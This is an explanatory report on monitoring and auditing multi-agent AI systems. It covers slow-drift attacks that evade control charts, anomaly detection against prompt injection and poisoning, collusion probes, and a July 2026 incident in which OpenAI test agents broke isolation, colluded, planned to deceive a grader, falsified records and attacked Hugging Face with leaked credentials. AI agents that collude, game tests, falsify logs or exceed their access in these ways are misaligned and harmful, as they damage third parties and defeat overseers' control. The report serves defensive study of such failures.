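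To test detection, the experimenters made one agent hostile from round 400. It answered a growing share of questions, up to 75%, with a planted phrase that the honest agents could store and pass on. When the increase took ten rounds, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 rounds, the chart's limits moved with the attack and it raised few alarms. The honest agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

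Helm and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times for each condition, using a simple program in place of the language model to save money. With limits at five standard deviations, a slow attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

### Can an adaptive baseline learn to accept harm?

A chart whose limits are regularly recalculated can miss a slow drift. Suppose the discount team's average starts at 40 messages a day and rises by 0.1 each day, and the owner recalculates the limits from the last ten days. The mean of those days lags 5.5 days behind, so the newest count is on average only about 0.55 messages above it, while the upper limit is about 4 above it. After 100 days the team averages 50 messages a day, and the chart has raised no more than its usual false alarms. With fixed limits, the average would have reached the upper limit of 44 after 40 days.

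A short baseline can also hide a sudden change. If the daily message count jumps from about 40 to 50, the first day raises an alarm. But that day enters the baseline and increases the mean and standard deviation, so the next day's upper limit is 51 and a second day with 50 messages raises no alarm. The owner can prevent this by leaving days with an alarm out of the baseline until somebody has investigated them, but this doesn't help with a slow rise, which never triggers an alarm.

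Helm and colleagues proved a general result for adaptive charts, that an attacker with enough hostile agents and enough time can move the group by any amount up to some ceiling while keeping the alarm rate as close to normal as it likes. The proof assumes that successive chart values are independent when nothing is wrong, which Helm and colleagues admit isn't true of their own simulations.

They also ran simulations with up to 100,000 agents. In one, 100 hostile agents slowly spread the phrase among 100,000 agents that each had about 1,000 contacts. By the end, 57% of the honest agents had stored it, yet the chart raised fewer alarms than in matching runs without an attack. An agent that stores the phrase won't necessarily repeat it, but the chart's failure to detect the spread is still serious.

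With a smaller set of questions, a single hostile agent reached every other agent, and in groups of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose to between 1.4 and 1.8 times its normal level. Helm and colleagues could detect this increase because they had 30 runs with 160 checks each, but an owner has only one system. If 1% of ordinary checks raise an alarm, 160 checks would average 1.6 alarms without the attack and at most 2.9 with it, too small a difference to notice.

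Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every slow attacker. This is plausible for a monitor that only measures change, but owners often know which things should not change. In the experiment, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers. A fixed baseline for those 40 would be unaffected by changes in the weather and might still reveal the spread of the planted phrase. Reid and colleagues recommend regularly checking the facts that agents rely on against an outside source. Such checks protect only the facts the owner thinks to check, because an attacker who knows which ones they are can avoid changing them.

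Another option is a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations instead of testing each value alone. With a fixed baseline, it can detect harm that builds slowly, but it also adds up legitimate drift. With a moving baseline, it has the same weakness as the adaptive chart, although an attack designed to evade one chart may not evade the other.

The experiments also had an advantage over live monitoring, because Helm and colleagues calculated the positions from complete runs, including answers given after the moment they were judging. A live monitor would have to fix its coordinates using data from an earlier period, and an attacker already active then could influence those coordinates.

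### Finding unusual runs in the logs

Control charts are suited to detecting gradual or lasting changes in a group. *LumiMAS* instead looks for individual runs that have gone wrong. It logs the start and end of each run, each agent's work, and every model call and tool use.

Its detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress a record and reconstruct it. They train only on normal runs, so they should reconstruct those well and unusual runs badly. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm. One detector uses figures such as running time and token counts, another uses the text the models write, and a third combines the two.

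The researchers tested the detectors on seven applications: two versions of a trip planner, an Instagram post writer, a property adviser, a program called GenFic, and two applications designed to provoke invented facts and biased answers. They collected over 2,000 normal runs of each and tested the detectors on 200 runs, half of which contained a failure.

The table compares the combined detector with a GPT-4o judge on the five applications built with the CrewAI framework. Each cell gives the share of bad runs that raised an alarm, followed by the share of normal runs that did.

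| Failure | Combined detector | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% / 12% | 21% / 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% / 33% | 93% / 11% |
| Attack in the user's request | 84% / 24% | 90% / 49% |
| Attack in a web page | 94% / 6% | 97% / 87% |
| Poisoned database | 61% / 65% | 89% / 30% |

The detector averaged 0.06 seconds per decision, compared with more than eight seconds for the judge. But it was useless against a poisoned database, where normal runs raised an alarm slightly more often than bad ones. The text-only detector did better there, at 71% and 28%. The good result for web pages may also be hard to repeat, because that attack used up a lot of resources by sending agents from one link to the next. A web page that changed only one fact would probably leave fewer signs.

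*LumiMAS* also passes each alarm to two language-model agents. One classifies the problem or dismisses the alarm, and the other looks for the agent that caused the problem. The classifying agent reduced false alarms by about 60% on average. An owner would also need to know how many true alarms it dismissed.

The detectors need retraining after some changes, such as the replacement of a tool. This takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor, so an owner could do it often. However, retraining on recent runs changes the baseline, and if harmful behaviour has gradually appeared in those runs, the detector learns to treat it as normal, as an adaptive chart does.

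### Checking events against written rules

Runtime verification checks events against written rules as they happen, so it needs no statistical baseline. Suppose the discount team may release a file only if the checker has approved its latest version. For each file, the monitor stores whether the last approval came after the last change. If coder A edits an approved file and the team then releases it without a new approval, the monitor raises an alarm.

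Slow drift can't change such a rule, and an alarm shows which rule the team broke. False alarms come only from a bad rule or a faulty record. But the monitor misses anything the rules don't cover. A rule that the price must be between zero and the full price would catch the charge of minus $2,800 from the discount example, but not the charge of $199.70 for a $200 order.

More structured messages make more rules possible. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that passes a request to a booking agent. If the assistant writes an ordinary sentence and omits the departure airport, the booking agent may guess. If the assistant has to fill in a form, a program can detect the empty field and stop the booking. A form with a field for the unit would also prevent the discount team's unit error, but somebody would have to think of including that field.

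Agents may also adapt to a fixed limit, as the retailer's stock agent did when it split its orders to avoid needing approval. A limit on the daily total would catch this kind of order splitting. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the levels that trigger automatic restrictions on a shared resource, so that agents can't work around them. That helps, but an agent that can keep trying different amounts may still discover the limit.

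### Nine true alerts among a thousand false ones

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Suppose a platform handles a million interactions a day, ten of which are harmful, and its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average day, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alerts and nine correct ones.

| | Interactions | Alerts |
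|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold, to 0.0009%.

The *LumiMAS* results look worse for everyday use if failures are rare. On average, the combined detector caught 77% of bad runs and flagged 27% of normal ones. Half of the test runs were bad, so about three quarters of the alarms were true. If only 1% of runs were bad, 1,000 runs would produce about eight true alarms and 264 false ones. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold using a set in which half of the runs were bad. A system that rarely fails would need a much stricter threshold, which would catch fewer failures.

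A second check on each alert can filter out false ones. If it has the same accuracy and makes independent errors, about eight true alerts and one false one remain each day. But two detectors that run on the same model may share many errors, and then most of the false alerts would remain.

Grouping alerts by agent can also help. Suppose 10,000 agents each start 100 of the million interactions, and one agent is responsible for all ten harmful ones. An ordinary agent causes an average of 0.1 false alerts a day, while the harmful agent causes about nine true ones. If the platform investigates only agents with at least five alerts in a day, it will almost certainly find the harmful agent. If false alerts are random, it will investigate an innocent agent less than once in three years. In practice, false alerts are less random, since an agent with an unusual but harmless job may cause them all day.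 Grouping fails if the harm is spread over ten agents with one harmful interaction each.

### Who acts on an alarm

At five minutes per alert, 1,009 alerts take 84 hours to review, which is a day's work for ten or eleven people. Reid and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers start approving by reflex and trusting the automated result. They recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When alerts exceed it, the owner should slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers.

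An owner can measure the reviewers' accuracy by mixing known failures into their work. If the reviewers catch 12 out of 20, they miss 40% of the failures they see. With a detector that catches 90% of harmful interactions, the whole process then stops only 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of those interactions.

Reviewers also need the authority to pause a team, withdraw its tools or undo its actions. Stopping the main agent may not be enough, because helper agents it has started can keep running unless they are stopped too.

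Some harm spreads too fast for people to respond. Reid and colleagues propose circuit breakers, automatic controls that slow or stop activity when it exceeds a limit. A platform that shut down an agent after every alert would shut down about a thousand harmless agents a day, so a mild, reversible response, such as a short delay, is better when the evidence is weak.

### Who can see the whole

In a governed system, the owner can collect every trace and put Helm and colleagues' questions to every agent. This is the easiest case to monitor, but the owner still has to reconstruct decisions whose reasons are spread across several agents' records.

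On a shared platform, each company sees only its own agents. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which agents choose an energy or insurance provider for their users. When one provider lowers its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The provider responds by raising its price, and the agents all move to the next provider. The platform's operator can see the whole market swinging back and forth, even though each user's record shows a single sensible decision.

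The operator can make access to agents' records a condition of joining the platform. Without such a condition, even the operator sees only what passes through the platform. Companies would also need a common system of agent identities and cryptographically signed records, so that investigators can trace an event across companies and detect later changes to the records.

In an open setting, nobody can see the whole collective by default. An outsider can read public posts on a forum such as Moltbook, but can't make every agent answer a set of test questions. No single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms. Organisations could pool what they see. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data. But similar methods for open populations of agents are at an early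 stage, and would cover only agents whose owners take part.

The lack of an overall view matters most if a group can do things that none of its members can do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of specialised agents. In a small example from the paper, one agent finds company filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a fourth coordinates the work. Testing each agent separately would not show that the group can produce the report.

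One proposal is to monitor the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters form among agents that exchange a lot of information. Because these abilities may grow gradually, monitors would follow trends as well as fixed thresholds.

Task results are probably a better guide than the amount of communication. The 16-agent coding teams that Destefanis and Aste studied succeeded in every run although very few pairs of agents exchanged repeated messages. The synergy measures described earlier might help too, but they become impractical for large groups.

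Tomašev and colleagues also propose a way to create an overall view of agents' activity where none exists. Agents would trade in closed markets, reach outside data only through approved gateways, and need human approval before their actions affect the real world. The operator could monitor agents at the gateways, but the approvals would again overload human reviewers. The operator would also see only the agents whose owners chose to join.

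## Auditing for collusion

Suppose coder A in the discount team privately writes to coder B, "Let's keep our functions simple and leave the unusual cases to the checker." This may be a sensible plan, since simple code has fewer bugs, or it may be an agreement to avoid the hard part of the job. The log would look the same either way, because the difference lies in the agents' goals and the effect on the team's work.

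An audit therefore has to show that two or more agents coordinated as a coalition, that they pursued a private aim, and that their coordination made the team do worse at its common aim. An agent that sabotages the work alone isn't colluding, because there is no coalition. Two coders who make the same honest mistake aren't colluding either, because they have no private aim, nor are two who plan to cut corners but then do their jobs properly, because they cause no loss. This definition only suits teams with a common aim, so it doesn't cover the petrol stations, which were competitors.

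### Measuring the loss

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion on cooperative tasks where the tester knows the best possible joint result. In one task, each agent chooses a ticket (a piece of work) in a software project. The team scores higher when the agents choose more tickets or more urgent ones, and lower when the tickets take more effort or two agents choose the same one. Each agent makes a single choice, so a program can try every combination to find the best one. In the other tasks, agents schedule meetings or manage patients and supplies in hospitals.

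Regret is the best possible score minus the actual score. Regret alone doesn't show collusion, because teams also lose points through honest mistakes. The auditor therefore asks what the score would have been if the coalition had chosen differently and everyone else had made the same choices.

Suppose agents A, B and C each run a hospital department. A and B can share their spare supplies or keep them, and C can operate on a patient today or postpone. The table shows the points for every combination.

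| A and B | C | A's points | B's points | C's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | Operates | 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Both share | Postpones | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Only one shares | Operates | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Only one shares | Postpones | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Both keep | Operates | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Both keep | Postpones | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |

A and B privately agree to keep their supplies but tell C that they will share. C operates, and the total is 12, so the regret is 18 − 12 = 6. If A and B had shared and C had still operated, the total would have been 18, so the coalition caused the whole loss. A and B each gained two points, which neither could have done alone.

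Now suppose A and B share, but C postpones by mistake. The regret is 2, but A and B could not have raised the total by choosing differently, so the audit gives no reason to suspect them.

Nakamura and colleagues also measure whether the coalition did better than the other agents. An agent's regret is how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. When C operates without supplies, it could have earned three more points by postponing, while A and B could not have done better. The coalition advantage is 3 − 0 = 3.

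This measure can miss harm. If C discovers the plan and postpones, it earns 3 points instead of 10, but postponing is the best choice it has left. C's regret and the coalition advantage are both zero, even though the total is still three points below the best possible.

A coalition can also gain without lowering the total reward. In the hospital experiments, coalitions that included the agent controlling the supplies usually had a positive advantage when they pursued their own reward, but the overall regret was about the same as in honest teams. Under the three-part definition this isn't collusion, unless the owner counts fairness between the agents as part of the common aim.

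### What 19 models did

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models in three conditions. In the control condition, all agents talked on one public channel. In the second, two randomly chosen agents also got a private channel, with no suggestion that they should collude. In the third, the experimenters also told the pair to maximise their combined reward. GPT-5.4 rated the evidence of collusion in the messages from 0 to 5.

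| Change from the control condition | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

They conclude that most models tend to collude when given a secret channel, but the second column doesn't support this. If the channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 11 or more of the 19 would rise about 32% of the time. If the instruction had no effect, 15 or more would rise only about 1% of the time, so the instruction probably did have an effect.

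The results in the paper's appendix support a similar conclusion. The private channel reliably changed what agents wrote, but there is no reliable evidence that it changed their actions. Averaged over the models, the channel alone raised the collusion rating by 0.51 points (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage in every task, with or without the instruction, and larger models generally gained less from the private channel than smaller ones. The best evidence of collusion without an instruction comes from GPT-4.1-mini. Over 50 pairs of runs, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 points, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. But the researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large effect in ten pairs. The 50 pairs seem to include those ten,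 which would exaggerate the effect.

Even a real gain wouldn't show that the two agents had a private aim. An extra channel lets them exchange more information, which may be enough to help them choose better tickets. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. One way to do so would be to give the control pair an extra channel that everyone can read.

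### Why messages and actions both matter

An auditor who compares the messages with the actions can get four results.

| | The coalition gains | The coalition doesn't gain |
|---|---|---|
| Messages suggest collusion | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| Messages look innocent | Hidden collusion | No evidence of collusion |

Kimi-K2 agents often attempted collusion without carrying it out. They discussed how to favour each other, then chose tickets that didn't help the coalition. To check whether other agents had taken the good tickets first, the researchers let the coalition choose first, but this made no significant difference. An auditor who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm.

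GPT-4.1-mini showed the opposite pattern. In the 50 pairs of runs, its coalitions gained an advantage while their collusion rating rose by only 0.13 points out of 5. An auditor reading only the messages would probably have missed this, and could not have told collusion from good teamwork by looking at the actions alone.

The judge's ratings are also imperfect. Three people rated 36 of the same transcripts, and Nakamura and colleagues compared their median rating with the judge's. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.67 on whether agents had colluded, but only 0.37 on whether they had tried to tamper with others' decisions.

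In another experiment, a language model monitored the private channel and posted any suspicious messages where every agent could see them. This reduced the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. However, the monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whether or not it affects anyone else, so it would also flag two coders sensibly dividing their work. The experimenters tested it only on pairs they had told to collude, so the result doesn't show how often it would disrupt honest teamwork.

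These audits were easier than a real one would be, because the experimenters already knew which agents formed the coalition. If an auditor tests all 1,013 possible coalitions among ten agents at a 1% false-alarm rate, about ten will be flagged even if no agents are colluding. The log may also be incomplete, for example if agents talk on an unauthorised message board, as they did in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

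### Reading a model's internal activity

If agents leave no evidence in their messages, an auditor with access to the models can examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on each agent and combined the scores for the group. In one set of tests, agents colluded without being told to and mentioned the coordination in the transcripts of only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so reading the messages more closely would have helped very little.

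The accuracy figures here are AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random colluding case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes trained on committee discussions scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game designed to leave no clear evidence in the messages, using the best method for each of four models. The probes transferred only partly to cases where agents colluded without being instructed to.

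### Three pitfalls

Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that results like these make probes look better than they are. In their main test, a committee of three to eight agents discusses a case for four rounds, then votes between two options, one of which the evidence supports. Some agents receive secret instructions to push the other option. In 412 of 1,000 attempts, all the colluders voted for that option.

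| Pitfall | Test that exposes it | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The data include the outcome | Score the discussion before the vote | AUROC of language-model judges falls from 0.97 to 0.67 |
| The data include the instruction | Compare colluders with agents that refuse, then remove the instruction | AUROC of the best probe falls from 1.00 to 0.61 |
| Public messages contain little evidence | Measure what the agents' public positions reveal | A reader of these positions catches 5% of attempts, while the probe catches 86% |

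The outcome is a problem because successful colluders, by definition, vote for their option. A rule that flags any committee with a vote for that option scores 0.990 after the vote and detects nothing before it. A monitor that detects collusion only after the decision is also of little use to an owner who wants to prevent it.

Every colluder in the earlier tests had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so the detectors may have been picking up the instruction rather than the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction with a note saying that they had decided to refuse. A probe trained like the one by Rose and colleagues scored 0.46 at telling colluders from these refusers, no better than guessing. A reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

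Training a probe on examples of refusers raised its score to 1.00. But when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, the score fell to 0.61. This drop may be partly because the probe was not trained on activations from such shortened text. In three repetitions with other models or tasks, the score fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction accounts for most of the signal but not all.

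In another experiment, the agents could choose whether to join the collusion. All of them had the same instruction, so a probe trained to separate colluders from refusers had to use some other information. It scored 0.73 at telling colluders from refusers without the instruction. This is reasonable evidence that the activations carry some information about the decision itself, but the best version of the probe detected only 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

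The third pitfall lies in comparing probes with monitors that read the messages. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. The probe may therefore have done better because it had access to more information, not because the text monitors missed evidence in the messages.

The 5% in the table is the share of attempts that one classifier could catch from the positions agents took. Mohsin and Rahman treat it as an upper limit for any monitor that reads the public messages, but two monitors in their own results exceeded it at the same false-alarm rate. A language-model judge caught 25% of attempts from those messages, and a simple word-counting classifier caught 20%. The agents' choice of words evidently revealed more than their positions did. The general point still holds, since even the best text monitor missed three quarters of the attempts.

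### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a collusion detector includes harmless cooperation that resembles collusion as closely as possible. In 600 of the committee discussions, some agents had a private channel and a private instruction to compare notes and make sure nobody overlooked evidence. Without such cases, almost any detector can seem accurate. A classifier that used only message length, number of messages, speaking position and committee size scored 0.88 at telling colluders from agents with no instruction, but 0.54 at telling colluders from refusers.

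The test cases also need to be new to the detector. Mohsin and Rahman wrote each instruction in five ways, and tested every probe on scenarios and wordings absent from its training data. They also moved a probe between the committee task and a code review task. It still ranked colluding groups above harmless ones almost perfectly, but an alarm threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% false alarms in one direction and 4.0% in the other. A system's owner would have to reset the threshold using harmless runs of that system.

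Finally, the tester has to state the false-alarm rate, because a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most collusion when false alarms are kept low. On the code review task, the rule that looked only at votes had an AUROC of 0.98 but caught only 15% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. According to Mohsin and Rahman, one set of tests by Rose and colleagues had at most 36 harmless cases, so even a result with no false alarms would only rule out rates above about 8%, which is a weak guarantee if real collusion is rare.

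Audits also need to cover collusion that nobody instructed. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents to pursue a collusive goal without instructions in their prompts. Their strongest probe scored 0.995 at distinguishing these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies. At its original threshold, it flagged every group with the hidden goal, but also 21% to 28% of the harmless groups.

The probe did no better than guessing on another team's recordings of agents that had started colluding on their own and discussed it openly. It scored 0.50, while a word-counting classifier scored 0.89. An owner who replaced a text monitor with this probe would have missed collusion written in plain language in the log.

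## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They discussed their plans in readable messages, so an auditor could have found the collusion without a probe, but only if they knew the messages existed.

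Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to let them run for days.

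About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness gave no access to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Impossibility may not fully explain this, since agents also spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the discussion.

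### How the agents organised

Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, where they could see traces of each other's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the repository. Other agents found it and replied, and they began using the repository as a message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

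About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined the board. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the new agent began dividing up the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, though this figure is rough because it combines two different ways of counting assignments. The agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be from 15% to 49%.

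The agents developed rules for working together: they claimed tasks, asked each other to wait, and vetoed plans. When one agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

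Some agents also recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but might produce information useful to the group. A tester looking only at individual scores would have counted the recruits' runs as failures, even when they helped the group.

### From cheating to an attack

According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents had found within four hours that they could cheat on any ExploitGym task by calculating the flag without breaking into the program. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way.

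OpenAI hadn't included that check. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had calculated. OpenAI might then have mistaken cheating for exceptional skill at hacking. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a scorer that didn't exist, and the attack on Hugging Face resulted from that search.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

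Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about activity on its internal systems.

### Reconstructing the events

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts and later received about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the message board in the test, bringing the total to about 1,300. Many were millions of tokens long.

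To check whether this collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find who had written them. They traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely author. They conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That claim is slightly too strong, because the exact 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%. The transcripts had gaps, so they contained only a little over 90% of the activity.

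The investigators also had a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They used text patterns to sort the entries by type. From 7 to 13 July, about 37,000 messages shared information or ideas and 19,000 asked questions or made requests. Only about 3,800 explicitly coordinated work, such as by claiming a task or asking others to wait. The investigators used a language model to sort messages by project. It couldn't reliably separate attempts to deceive the scorer from attempts to alter the logs, so they combined those two categories.

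People couldn't read all of this in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often unreliable". One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models used in the attack, and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that their analysis agents had lied, but couldn't rule it out. Repeating the analysis with an unrelated model would have been a useful check. The same check would be useful when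 a coder and a checker share a model.

### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of what the agent had done. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise once somebody looked. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and they rarely discussed hiding their actions from people.

The true share is probably higher. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, and a later search designed to find them still missed some known cases. More careful falsification would also have been harder to detect. The investigators think they would have seen intermediate attempts if agents had learned to hide their actions completely, which is reasonable but relies on the same transcripts.

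The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the repository and could probably have changed or deleted old messages. Wijk and colleagues saw failed attempts to do this and no successful ones, but they had no transcripts from the last days before OpenAI made the copy.

### Where the accounts differ

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
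|---|---|---|
| Period | Mainly 7 to 13 July | April to July |
| Main aim of the attack | Information about the scorer | Solutions to the tasks |
| Falsified records | Present in about 7% of transcripts | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see |
| Role of training | Not investigated | Training had rewarded similar behaviour |
| Earlier warnings | Not investigated | OpenAI received alerts but let the tests continue or resume |

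The disagreement about the agents' aim is smaller than it looks. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%, but the investigators didn't check these labels in detail. The difference still matters for prevention. Removing answers from the internet might stop agents that want solutions, but not agents that want to know how the test is graded. (In the coding experiments by Destefanis and Aste, agents had also looked for the hidden tests.)

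The disagreement about the records is harder to explain. The falsifications appeared in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied, and Wijk and colleagues think that a model grading the agents would probably have used the same kind of transcript. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a different record, or OpenAI may not have counted small tests. The investigators published their report before seeing OpenAI's, so they couldn't address the difference.

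OpenAI's report covers events that the outside investigation left out. During training, agents had occasionally communicated through improvised channels, and the training had rewarded this. In one training run, the overall rate of such communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply. Nobody designed the July collective, but OpenAI had unintentionally trained its main model in some of the habits the collective required.

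OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the repository as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, after the repository failed, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company rebuilt the repository, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were communicating again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

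OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI already knew what the system had to find, and it reports no false-alarm rate. The people who received the June alert let the test continue, so an earlier alarm would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

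### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the basic terms of the work. It also limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private version, and commented on the report's emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

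A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argues that the investigation was not truly independent because METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents and for free use of its models. The commenter praises the investigators' work but blames OpenAI for benefiting from the appearance of independence without accepting full scrutiny.

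Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some of their judgments during drafting and editing. But they stand by their conclusions, and say they disclosed in the report any removal by OpenAI that they considered important. They add that OpenAI gave them more data when they asked and invited them back twice, and they regard the arrangement as a good precedent.

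Both sides have a point. The investigators published a finding about falsified records that conflicts with OpenAI's account, which is good evidence that they didn't simply repeat the company's view. But the investigation's scope was narrow, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI, the party with the most to lose, for information about training, earlier warnings and the response. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and weeks before the two reports appeared, METR called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

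### Lessons for evaluators

Isolation needs its own test, because separate sandboxes didn't isolate agents that shared a repository. Blocking one route after the June break-in didn't stop them from communicating either. Before a large evaluation, a tester could place capable agents in separate sandboxes and ask them to exchange a harmless code word through anything they share. The tester should repeat this after every repair and across successive runs, because later agents can use information that earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access.

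If isolation fails and 1,200 agents share discoveries, their results aren't 1,200 independent measurements, so the usual confidence intervals will be much too narrow. The score may also reflect what the group can do rather than what one agent can do alone.

An evaluator should protect records of the agents' activity by storing them where the agents have no access, and should compare them with a second source, such as network traffic recorded outside the sandbox. If the two differ, the evaluator knows which runs to examine. Copying the records at regular intervals would also limit how much an agent could change later.

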